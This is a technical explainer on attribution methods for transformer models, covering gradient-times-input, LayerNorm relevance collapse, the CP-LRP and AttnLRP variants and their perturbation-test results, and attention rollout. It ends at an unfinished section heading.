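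A head with one fixed query and two tokens is enough to show the effect. Let the tokens carry the single numbers 2 and −4, and let each attention score be 0.183 times the token's number. The softmax then gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is $0.75 \cdot 2 - 0.25 \cdot 4 = 0.5$. Let the target score be three times the output, or 1.5. The derivative for each token is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = 3\,\alpha_i\,\bigl[1 + 0.183\,(x_i - 0.5)\bigr]$$

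The 1 in the bracket comes from the token's content, and the other term comes from the change in the attention weights. Multiplying by the inputs gives:

| | From content | From attention weights | Gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token carrying 2 | 4.50 | 1.24 | 5.74 |
| Token carrying −4 | −3.00 | 2.47 | −0.53 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 3.71 | 5.21 |

The scores add up to more than three times the target score. The second token gets a score near zero, although it takes 3 points off the target score. Making its number slightly more negative would lower the output further but also shrink its attention weight, and the two effects almost cancel. If the query came from a third token, that token would receive another 3.71, bringing the total to 8.92.

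### LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$y_c = \frac{x_c - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

Proposition 3.2 states how much relevance survives:

$$\sum_c R(x_c) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_c R(y_c)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the surviving share is about 0.001%. Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse. The share is larger when the variance is tiny, reaching about 9% at a variance of 0.0001. Ali and colleagues describe the mean as running over tokens, but language models usually take it over the channels of one token. The algebra is the same, so each token's own total collapses.

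Gradient-times-input stops adding up because LayerNorm is scale-invariant. Doubling every entry of a vector doubles both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so the output hardly changes. The sum of gradient-times-input over a token's channels is the rate at which the target score changes as the whole vector grows or shrinks, so this sum must be close to zero. The gradient formula in *Observable Propagation* (2023) shows the same thing geometrically, since it contains a projection that removes any component along the centred input. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring step but is equally scale-invariant.

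In this example, a token has three channels with values 1, 2 and 6, and the target score is the third normalized value, 1.39. Gradient-times-input gives the channels 0.04, −0.11 and 0.07. These cancel, so the token's total score is zero. If we treat the standard deviation as a constant, the scores are −0.15, −0.31 and 1.85, which add up to 1.39.

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, is complete in theory and so should avoid this problem, but software approximates the average with a fixed number of steps. If the baseline is zero, the path only changes the length of the vector, and LayerNorm's output depends on length only very close to zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about 99% of the change in the output happens in the first fiftieth of the path. Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps, found that the attributions added up to something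 far from the target score, and proved that any fixed number of steps has this instability.

### What the residual connection saves

If LayerNorm destroyed everything that passed through it, every gradient-times-input map of a deep transformer would be blank. The residual connection prevents this. Most current decoders normalize the input of each block but not the vector that the residual connection carries:

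$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $F_l$ is the whole block, including its normalization. Relevance that goes into the block collapses, while relevance on the residual path passes through unchanged. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) gives some experimental support for this. A model with two layers of attention on normalized inputs and no residual connections easily became scale-invariant, but in a full transformer the residual path broke the invariance. The full model compensated by making its attention outputs larger than the residual vectors, so the residual path may sometimes preserve little relevance.

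In a vision-language model, the first layer's attention heads receive each visual token through a normalization, so what they take directly from the token adds almost nothing to its gradient-times-input score at the language model's input. The score comes from the residual path and from how later layers use it.

The residual connection also doesn't help at the final normalization, because there is no path around it from the last block to the logits. As a simplified example, suppose the final layer divides a two-entry vector by its length, and the logit is five times the first entry of the result. If the vector is (3, 4), the logit is 3. Suppose (2, 3) of that vector came along the residual path from the input and a block added (1, 1). Holding the length constant when taking the gradient gives the input's part a score of 2 and the block's part a score of 1, which add up to the logit. With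 the ordinary gradient, gradient-times-input gives them −0.16 and 0.16, which add up to 0 and reverse the order.

Putting the layers together gives a general result for decoders of this type. Each block's normalization removes what the block contributed, and the final normalization sets the total at the top to zero. Ignoring $\epsilon$, what remains at the input is

$$\sum_i R_i = -\sum_l F_l(x_l) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{l+1}}$$

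with the products summed over all tokens. The input scores add up to minus the combined gradient-times-output of all the blocks. This number can have either sign and has no fixed relation to the logit. In the original transformer and in BERT, an early text model, the normalization comes after the addition, so the residual path runs through it as well.

The error in the total changes the ranking, rather than just making the whole map brighter or darker, because the network has parallel paths and the error differs between them. Mehri and colleagues illustrate this with $f(a, c) = a^2 + c$, where $a^2$ stands for a block that multiplies features and $c$ for a residual path. At $a = 3$ and $c = 10$, the terms are 9 and 10, but gradient-times-input gives 18 and 10, which ranks $a$ above $c$.

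### The repair

Ali and colleagues replace the two implicit rules with rules that conserve relevance. For attention heads, they treat the attention weights as constants. The head is then a linear layer, and the basic LRP rule applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,\alpha_{ji}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,\alpha_{ji'}}\,R(y_j) \qquad \text{(AH-rule)}$$

For LayerNorm, they treat the division by the standard deviation as multiplication by a constant, which leaves only the centring step. With $N$ for the number of values in the mean, and $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is

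$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j) \qquad \text{(LN-rule)}$$

The constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

To apply these formulas, it is enough to detach the attention weights and the standard deviation, then run ordinary gradient-times-input. In the two-token head, this leaves only the content column, so the scores are 4.5 and −3, which sum to 1.5. Detaching also slightly reduces the computation in the backward pass. On short film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient-times-input.

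This version of LRP, often called CP-LRP, is therefore gradient-times-input computed with an altered backward pass. The model's answer stays the same, but the derivatives are those of a different function, in which the attention weights and normalization factors are frozen at their current values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls such a function a replacement model. So in a transformer, LRP and ordinary gradient methods differ mainly in which derivatives they keep.

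This repair discards derivatives that carry information. With the attention weights frozen, the query gets no relevance from the head. In the question "Is there a tennis racket?", the word "racket" may matter mainly because it directs attention to the right patches, but CP-LRP would assign it no relevance for that. A later variant, AttnLRP, therefore propagates relevance through the attention weights.

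### The tests of 2022

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation by plotting the sum of the scores against the model's output for two transformers. With both rules, the points lay close to the diagonal, and the small remaining errors probably came from biases. With plain gradient-times-input, the points were not close to the diagonal, and on one of the two models the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. Attention rollout and Generic Attention Explainability, a form of gradient-weighted attention, also failed to conserve.

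They then ran perturbation tests on nine datasets. Seven were text classification tasks, including film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and tweets. The other two used Graphormer, a transformer for graphs. In BACE, the graphs are molecules. In MNIST superpixels, each node is a small patch of a handwritten digit. The activation test is an insertion test that starts with an empty graph, or with a sentence in which every word is a placeholder, and tracks the probability of the correct class. Five of the nine datasets give the following areas, where higher is better:

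| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Tweet emotions | BACE | MNIST superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | .516 | .624 | .324 |
| Attention rollout | .713 | .738 | .554 | .653 | .358 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | .821 | .872 | .675 | .675 | .426 |
| Gradient-times-input | .847 | .920 | .652 | .646 | .942 |
| LRP, AH-rule only | .855 | .911 | .675 | .645 | .942 |
| LRP, LN-rule only | .907 | .935 | .735 | .702 | .947 |
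| LRP, both rules | .908 | .939 | .750 | .707 | .948 |

LRP with both rules came first on all nine datasets. Most of the gain came from the LN-rule, as expected from the collapse in LayerNorm. The AH-rule alone made a small difference, and on IMDB and BACE it did slightly worse than using neither rule.

Gradient-times-input beat gradient-weighted attention on six of the nine datasets, even though its relevance scores don't add up to the model's output. The gap was very large on the MNIST superpixels, where Ali and colleagues found that the attention-based methods gave too much relevance to uninformative background patches. Averaging the attention in only the last layer scored .862 there, so the problem may be how the other methods combine layers.

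A second test removed the parts with the smallest absolute scores first and measured how far the logits moved, so lower was better. On SST-2, gradient-times-input got 2.10, gradient-weighted attention 2.26 and the repaired LRP 1.56. On MNIST superpixels, they got 18.06, 59.81 and 17.49. LRP with both rules had the lowest error on all nine datasets, but LRP with only the AH-rule did worse than gradient-times-input on three of them.

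These were small classifiers, and the Graphormer models had only two layers. None of them generated text or combined a photograph with a question, so the results are better evidence of why the methods differ than of which one will work best on a vision-language model.

### A later repair for vision transformers

Mehri and colleagues extended the repair to image classifiers with LibraGrad, which detaches the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator, as Ali and colleagues do. It also detaches the ratio $f(z)/z$ in smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU, as Arras and colleagues do. Some feed-forward blocks multiply two branches that both depend on the input, which doubles the relevance, so LibraGrad halves the gradient of each branch.

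Mehri and colleagues tested the repair on seven large vision transformers with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, removing the highest-ranked patches first. Their deletion score rises as the model's accuracy falls, so higher is better. Gradient-times-input averaged 30.7, barely above the 25.4 for removing patches in random order, and the repair raised it to 45.1. They also report that, in a localization test against object outlines, the repair raised the score from 39.9 to 54.8, compared with 38.3 for random maps.

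The comparison with gradient-weighted attention had a different result from the one in 2022. On the six models where both methods apply, gradient-weighted attention averaged 48.7 without repair, while repaired gradient-times-input averaged about 44. The order depended on the model, with repaired gradient-times-input leading 64.1 to 40.7 on EVA2-S and trailing 47.7 to 64.6 on DeiT3-H. The best method overall, at 64.2, was repaired FullGrad+, which adds up gradient-times-input scores from every layer and includes the biases.

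Mehri and colleagues' results include exceptions to the improvement they describe as universal. On a smaller model, ViT-B, the repair raised gradient-times-input's average score over four datasets only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on bone X-rays the score fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

They also removed the corrections one at a time from repaired FullGrad+ on EVA2-S:

| Version | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 |
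| Without the activation correction | 71.6 |
| Without the correction for multiplied branches | 67.0 |
| Without the attention correction | 65.2 |
| Without the LayerNorm correction | 49.9 |
| Without the attention and LayerNorm corrections | 61.2 |
| No corrections | 48.0 |

LayerNorm again matters most. Oddly, correcting attention but not LayerNorm does worse than correcting neither, so a partial repair can backfire.

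*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 Small, a text model, with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. It tests attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation with one from another input. Removing LayerNorm did not make these estimates more accurate, which suggests that other nonlinear parts of a transformer also make gradients unreliable. The result doesn't contradict Proposition 3.2, because attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations, and scale invariance only forces the gradient times the activation itself to be zero.

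### Does conservation make an attribution faithful?

Both repairs assume that attributions should add up. Mehri and colleagues call this a necessary condition for faithful interpretation, but that claim is too strong for the ranking of patches. Multiplying the two-token head's scores by 1.5/5.21 makes them add up, turning 5.74 and −0.53 into 1.65 and −0.15, without changing their ranking. A perturbation test that uses only the ranking would therefore give the same result. If the repairs improve the ranking, they must do so by changing the balance between paths inside the network.

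The experiments also separate the two properties. On MNIST superpixels, the sums from gradient-times-input ran almost opposite to the model's output, yet its activation score was .942, against .948 for the repaired version. Mehri and colleagues measured the conservation error, which is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the model's output, for several methods on the seven vision transformers:

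| Method | Average conservation error | Average deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| Gradient-times-input | 8.3 | 30.7 |
| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| CP-LRP | 216.1 | 39.8 |

The two methods with the smallest errors have the worst deletion scores. CP-LRP has by far the largest error, even though its rules are designed to conserve relevance. Some of that error may arise because the rules don't cover multiplied branches, smooth activations or biases.

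*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason not to trust attributions just because they add up. It covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that are complete, meaning that the attributions sum to the output minus its value at a baseline, and linear, meaning that features which don't interact get the same scores as they would alone. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, no way of using these attributions beats random guessing in the worst case at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output.

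Suppose a model has a single input, and its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input. A complete method's scores must add up to the change in output, so it must give that input a score of 1 whether the output is rising or falling at that point. The score therefore doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to LRP, which has no baseline in this sense. It also concerns the worst case over many models rather than a typical trained one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first, then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

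In the two-token head, setting the first token's number to zero and letting the attention weights adjust lowers the target score by 5.40, while zeroing the second token raises it by 2.04. Plain gradient-times-input gives the tokens 5.74 and −0.53, and the repaired version gives them 4.5 and −3, so the plain version is closer for the first token and the repaired version is closer for the second. Each method's absolute errors sum to about 1.9 over the two tokens, although only the repaired version conserves the score.

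## Why do LRP variants for transformers disagree with one another?

LRP variants for transformers disagree mainly because they handle multiplication differently. A transformer multiplies attention weights by value vectors, queries by keys and, in many language models, one branch of a feed-forward block by another. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing the product's relevance between them. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the value vectors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives half the relevance to the attention weights and follows it back to the queries and keys.

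### The rules of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues derive their LRP rules from Taylor expansions. Each expansion approximates an operation by its slope at a reference point and puts the remainder in a bias term. A rule can let the bias term absorb relevance or distribute that relevance among the inputs. Much of the disagreement between LRP variants comes from the choice of reference point and the treatment of the bias term.

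AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Achtibat and colleagues also derive this rule from Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all orders of adding the inputs. With zero as the baseline, the product is zero unless both factors are present, so they receive equal credit. Zero is a slightly odd baseline for an attention weight, though, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero, and setting all the attention scores to zero would give each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$.

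An attention head adds up many such products. Its output for receiving token $j$ in channel $p$ is $O_{jp} = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_{ip}$, where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $v$ the value. AttnLRP first divides the output's relevance among the terms of the sum with the epsilon-rule, then halves each term's share:

$$R(\alpha_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{\alpha_{ji} v_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R(O_{jp}) \qquad R(v_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{\alpha_{ji} v_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

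Without the 2 in the denominator, the weights and the values would each receive all of the relevance, doubling the total. The same two steps split the relevance of an attention score between the query and the key.

Between the weights and the scores lies the softmax. Write $s_i$ for the attention score of token $i$. The rule is

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Bigl(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Bigr)$$

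AttnLRP uses the slope of the softmax at the actual scores and assigns the remainder to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias term by arguing that a softmax outputs $1/N$ even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores.

The rule assumes that the slope at the current scores is a good guide to their whole effect. This fails when one token takes nearly all the attention, because the slope is then close to zero. The queries and keys receive almost no relevance, even if the query is the reason the head attends to that token. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the vanishing slope but point out that relevance still flows through the value path.

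Some earlier variants conserved relevance at the softmax, either by passing each weight's relevance directly to its score or by dividing the bias equally. Both approaches can give a large relevance to a score near zero, and the next step can then turn it into much larger relevances of opposite sign. Suppose a score of 0.001 is the sum of two query-key products, 1 and −0.999. If the score has a relevance of 1, the epsilon-rule gives the products about 1000 and −999. On LLaMA 2-7b, a text-only model, Achtibat and colleagues saw relevances between $-10^{15}$ and $10^{15}$ with these variants, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP. AttnLRP avoids this problem because it multiplies by the score $s_i$, so a tiny score gets a tiny relevance.

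Like CP-LRP, AttnLRP treats the divisor in normalization layers as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule by expanding around zero, whereas they derive their softmax rule by expanding around the actual input. They switch because expanding around the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance at a normalization layer. That is a sensible practical reason, but it means the theory doesn't determine a single reference point for the whole network.

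AttnLRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, as LRP usually does. This assumes that the function has no bias of its own, which is true of SiLU and GELU. For linear layers, AttnLRP uses the epsilon-rule in language models and mostly the gamma-rule in vision transformers.

### What happens to a word that steers attention

CP-LRP assigns no relevance to a word like "racket" for directing attention to the right patches, although the word can still receive relevance for the content it passes through its value vectors.

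The two-token head from the previous section shows how much this can hide. Its tokens carry the numbers 2 and −4, its attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the target score is 1.5. Suppose a third token supplies the query, 0.183, and each attention score is the query times the token's number.

AttnLRP splits the 1.5 into 4.5 and −3 for the two terms of the head's output. The values receive half of each, 2.25 and −1.5, and the attention weights receive the other half. The softmax rule turns the weights' relevance into 0.62 and 1.24 for the attention scores. Each score is a product of the query and a key, so the keys get half of its relevance, 0.31 and 0.62, and the query gets the other half, 0.93 in total.

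| | Token carrying 2 | Token carrying −4 | Query token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 5.74 | −0.53 | 3.71 | 8.92 |
| CP-LRP | 4.50 | −3.00 | 0 | 1.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.56 | −0.88 | 0.93 | 2.60 |
| Fall in target score when zeroed | 5.40 | −2.04 | 4.50 | |

Setting the query to zero makes the head attend equally to both tokens, and the target score falls from 1.5 to −3. CP-LRP assigns the query token no relevance for this effect, while AttnLRP assigns it relevance equal to only about a fifth of the drop. AttnLRP also breaks conservation in this example, because the bias term of the softmax receives a relevance of −1.10.

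The three tokens rank in the same order in every row, so a ranking test could not distinguish the methods here. It could in a longer prompt, because a steering word with zero relevance would rank below every irrelevant word with a small positive score.

Achtibat and colleagues show two differences of this kind on real text. They asked LLaMA 2-7b how high a 1922 expedition climbed on Mount Everest, according to a passage in the prompt. AttnLRP put the most relevance on the correct figure in the passage, whereas CP-LRP put a lot on the start-of-sequence marker and on words such as "attracts". They also asked the larger Mixtral 8x7b which country Normandy is in. AttnLRP highlighted "France" most strongly and CP-LRP highlighted "Normandy". The AttnLRP maps look more plausible, but CP-LRP's emphasis on "Normandy" may also reflect evidence the model used, since the model surely needs to find that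 word in the passage before it can read off the country.

### Both variants as altered gradients

Software can compute CP-LRP as gradient-times-input by detaching the attention weights and normalization factors. Arras and colleagues show that a similar trick works for AttnLRP. They replace each product of two input-dependent numbers $a$ and $b$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

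The value is still $ab$, but the derivative with respect to each factor is halved, so each factor gets half the relevance. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already gradient-times-input.

Where a head multiplies attention weights by values, plain gradient-times-input assigns the full relevance to each factor and so counts it twice. CP-LRP assigns all of it to the values, while AttnLRP splits it equally between the values and the attention weights. AttnLRP halves the relevance again at the query-key product, so within a single head the query receives a quarter of what plain gradient-times-input would send it.

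Arras and colleagues found the gradient version to be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing AttnLRP software. Other papers have adopted the same formulation, including *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses it to find which past values a forecasting model relies on. RelP, a 2025 variant, keeps the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does.

How an LRP variant treats attention is a separate choice from how it treats other products. LibraGrad, for instance, holds the attention weights constant but halves the gradient in feed-forward blocks that multiply two branches. Two methods that count as "LRP with constant attention" can therefore give different maps.

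### AttnLRP's perturbation results

Achtibat and colleagues ran perturbation tests on image classifiers and on LLaMA 2-7b. They replaced pixels or whole token vectors with zeros in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and tracked the logit. If an attribution is faithful, the logit should fall quickly when the most relevant inputs go first and slowly when the least relevant do. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better and a random order scores about zero. They used 3,200 ImageNet photographs, 4,000 film review samples, and 4,000 Wikipedia samples for next-word prediction.

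| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

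AttnLRP comes first in every column, but the results for the three vision transformers (the ViT models) differ from those for LLaMA. On ViT-B-16, switching CP-LRP from the epsilon-rule to the gamma-rule raises its score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, which also uses the gamma-rule there, scores only 0.13 higher. On ViT-L-32, the gap between AttnLRP and gamma-rule CP-LRP is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.04 on each score. Comparing AttnLRP with the original CP-LRP on images therefore mostly measures the difference between the gamma-rule and the epsilon-rule.

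Achtibat and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. For vision transformers, they recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, if speed matters. They think these models have noisier gradients than language models, possibly because text is made of discrete tokens. They chose the gamma values by searching with perturbation tests, and they warn that other models may need different ones.

On LLaMA the gap is larger, but attention accounts for only about half of it. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP everywhere and switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

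| Rules | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Also in multiplied feed-forward branches | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in expert routing | no such layers | no such layers | 0.96 |

The last column gives the result of a localization test, the share of correctly answered questions for which the highest-scoring token lay in the passage's marked answer. Mixtral uses another softmax to choose which feed-forward blocks process each token, and this routing step brought almost as large a gain as attention did.

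Ali and colleagues did not discuss multiplied branches or routing when they proposed the constant-attention rules, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend CP-LRP themselves, and they treated the nonlinear factor as a constant in both cases. A version that held attention constant but halved the relevance in the feed-forward branches might close much of the gap on LLaMA. In their account, Flan-T5-XL has neither multiplied branches nor routing, and the two variants scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the localization test with that model.

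### The same function, two attributions

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should get the same explanation.

Their example is $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the first backward step gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If it computes $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

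| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP's product rule, $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP's product rule, $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient-times-input, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Fall in output when zeroed, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Gradient-times-input doesn't have this problem because derivatives depend only on the function. But its attributions add up to 72 for an output of 24. Halving the relevance at each product prevents this.

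You and colleagues then tested the effect in a small network with attention but no softmax. Without the softmax, the network can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first without changing the output. They trained it to 85% accuracy on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, then ran both orders with the same weights. The AttnLRP scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but their correlations with the effect of zeroing each pixel were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of zeroing pixels, so invariance to the order doesn't guarantee a good attribution.

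The objection is weaker for an ordinary transformer. The softmax sits between the two products, so nobody can regroup them, and You and colleagues say that this rules out a direct test. They suggest only that standard attention may have the same problem. The three-number example also has a natural fix, because Achtibat and colleagues state their rule for any number of factors. Software that applied the rule to the whole product would give each input 8, however the network grouped them. Similarly, You and colleagues propose merging larger parts of the attention block before applying a rule.

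The flaw still matters for interpretation, because an AttnLRP score of 12 depends partly on how someone arranged the computation. We also have no reason to treat equal splitting as the only correct way to divide credit.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues also compared the two variants with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit falls when one word is removed. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer text model, on two sets of film reviews, SST (short texts) and IMDB (longer ones). For each review, they masked each token in turn so that the others could not attend to it, then correlated the resulting changes in the logit with the attributions. They also ran the two-order perturbation test.

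| | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, perturbation score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. On IMDB, the two agree with it about equally well, and You and colleagues suggest this is because words in longer reviews carry overlapping information. They also say that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP in insertion and deletion tests, but in their results this is true only on SST, and by a small margin.

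They blame the softmax rule for two reasons. When attention is uniform because all the scores are near zero, the weights reflect a default and not evidence in the input, yet LRP still spreads relevance over the tokens. When the scores are large but similar, attention is also nearly uniform, and removing one token could change a lot even though the slope barely reflects this. To find where the rule does harm, they switched it off in different layers. Agreement improved most when they did this in the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST when they changed one layer at a time. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's rule could be the better choice.

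The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the softmax, because CP-LRP both skips the softmax and sends all of the relevance to the values instead of half. Either change could improve the agreement, as You and colleagues partly recognize when they attribute the gap to both.

Leave-one-out is also a questionable reference. On IMDB, removing words in the order of their leave-one-out scores gives a perturbation score of 3.14, less than half the score of either LRP variant. If a review contains five words of praise and any four are enough for the model's answer, each word has a small leave-one-out score, even though removing all five would change the answer. The SST results are therefore a good reason to doubt AttnLRP as an estimate of the effect of removing single words, but weaker evidence about which variant better identifies everything the model relied on.

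### Results that depend on the model

Arras and colleagues also ran AttnLRP on their verb test, where the target score is the logit difference between the verb's singular and plural forms. The table shows how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Random | Gradient-times-input | LRP with constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8% | 29% | 69% | 78% |
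| BERT-large | 8% | 21% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-2 small | 28% | 26% | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-2 XL | 28% | 32% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24% | 37% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24% | 38% | 75% | 89% |

AttnLRP does better than the other variant on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues say they don't yet understand why, since the models have mostly similar components. Llama multiplies feed-forward branches together, which may explain part of the large gap there, but BERT and GPT-2 don't, so this can't explain why their results differ. Both variants do far better than gradient-times-input on all six models, and that gap is much larger than the one between the two variants.

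*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared the two variants on 60 language model failures and found that they did about equally well and that both beat a gradient baseline. Sixty cases are too few to rule out a modest difference, but they are all errors, which tests restricted to correct answers leave out.

### Relevance that belongs to a position

A transformer also needs information about each token's position. Many vision transformers add a positional embedding, a vector that encodes a patch's location, to the vector that encodes its content. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP for transformers has been missing positional attribution, and its method is known as PA-LRP.

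Suppose that in one channel the content contributes 1, the position contributes 3, and their sum has a relevance of 2. The epsilon-rule assigns 0.5 to the content and 1.5 to the position. A map that shows only the content's share therefore omits three quarters of the relevance. If the map shows the relevance of the sum instead, it keeps the full amount, but some of what it attributes to the patch is due to the patch's location.

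Language models such as LLaMA instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so position acts only through the attention weights. CP-LRP sends no relevance through those weights, so it can't credit position. AttnLRP does, but without a separate rule for position, all the relevance goes to the tokens.

How much this matters probably depends on the question. For "Is there any red circle to the left of a blue pentagon?", a patch's location is part of the evidence, so a map that drops the positional share could understate the patches that determine the answer. Location should matter less for "Is there a tennis racket?" PA-LRP's results on DeiT, a family of image classifiers, were mixed, so a separate rule for position is not a clear improvement for images.

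## What does gradient-weighted attention compute, and how is it related to the other two?

Gradient-weighted attention scores each link between two tokens by multiplying the attention weight by the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight. Within a single head, this product equals the relevance that CP-LRP assigns to the same link if both methods start from the same gradient at the head's output. The final maps differ because gradient-weighted attention then discards the negative products and combines the layers with a formula from attention rollout.

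### Attention rollout

A large attention weight in a late layer points to a position, but by then the vector at that position may hold content from many other tokens. To trace this mixing back to the input, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention matrix over its heads, add the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply the layers together:

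$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\,\hat A_1$$

Each entry adds up all the paths from one input token to one final position. Suppose the attention weight from the last position to the word "racket" is 0.6 in layer 2, and the weight from "racket" to a patch is 0.5 in layer 1. With both weights halved, this path adds $0.3 \cdot 0.25 = 0.075$ to the patch's score. Some versions, such as the formula in *GMAR* (2025), use $A_l + I$ without halving. This doubles every matrix, so it changes the scale of the map but not the ranking.

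Rollout assumes that tokens mix linearly in proportion to their attention weights and that the residual connection always supplies half of the result. It uses neither the value vectors nor the feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation under this approximation, not of how the hidden states evolve.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a placeholder, measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these changes with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a DistilBERT model for film reviews, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09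 to 0.13.

Both models were encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, where tokens can attend only to earlier ones, rollout will favour the early tokens without a correction. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout on a generative decoder produced large artifacts at the last two image patches. The causal mask may be responsible there too, although the bias was towards late patches rather than early tokens.

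### Two ways to add a gradient

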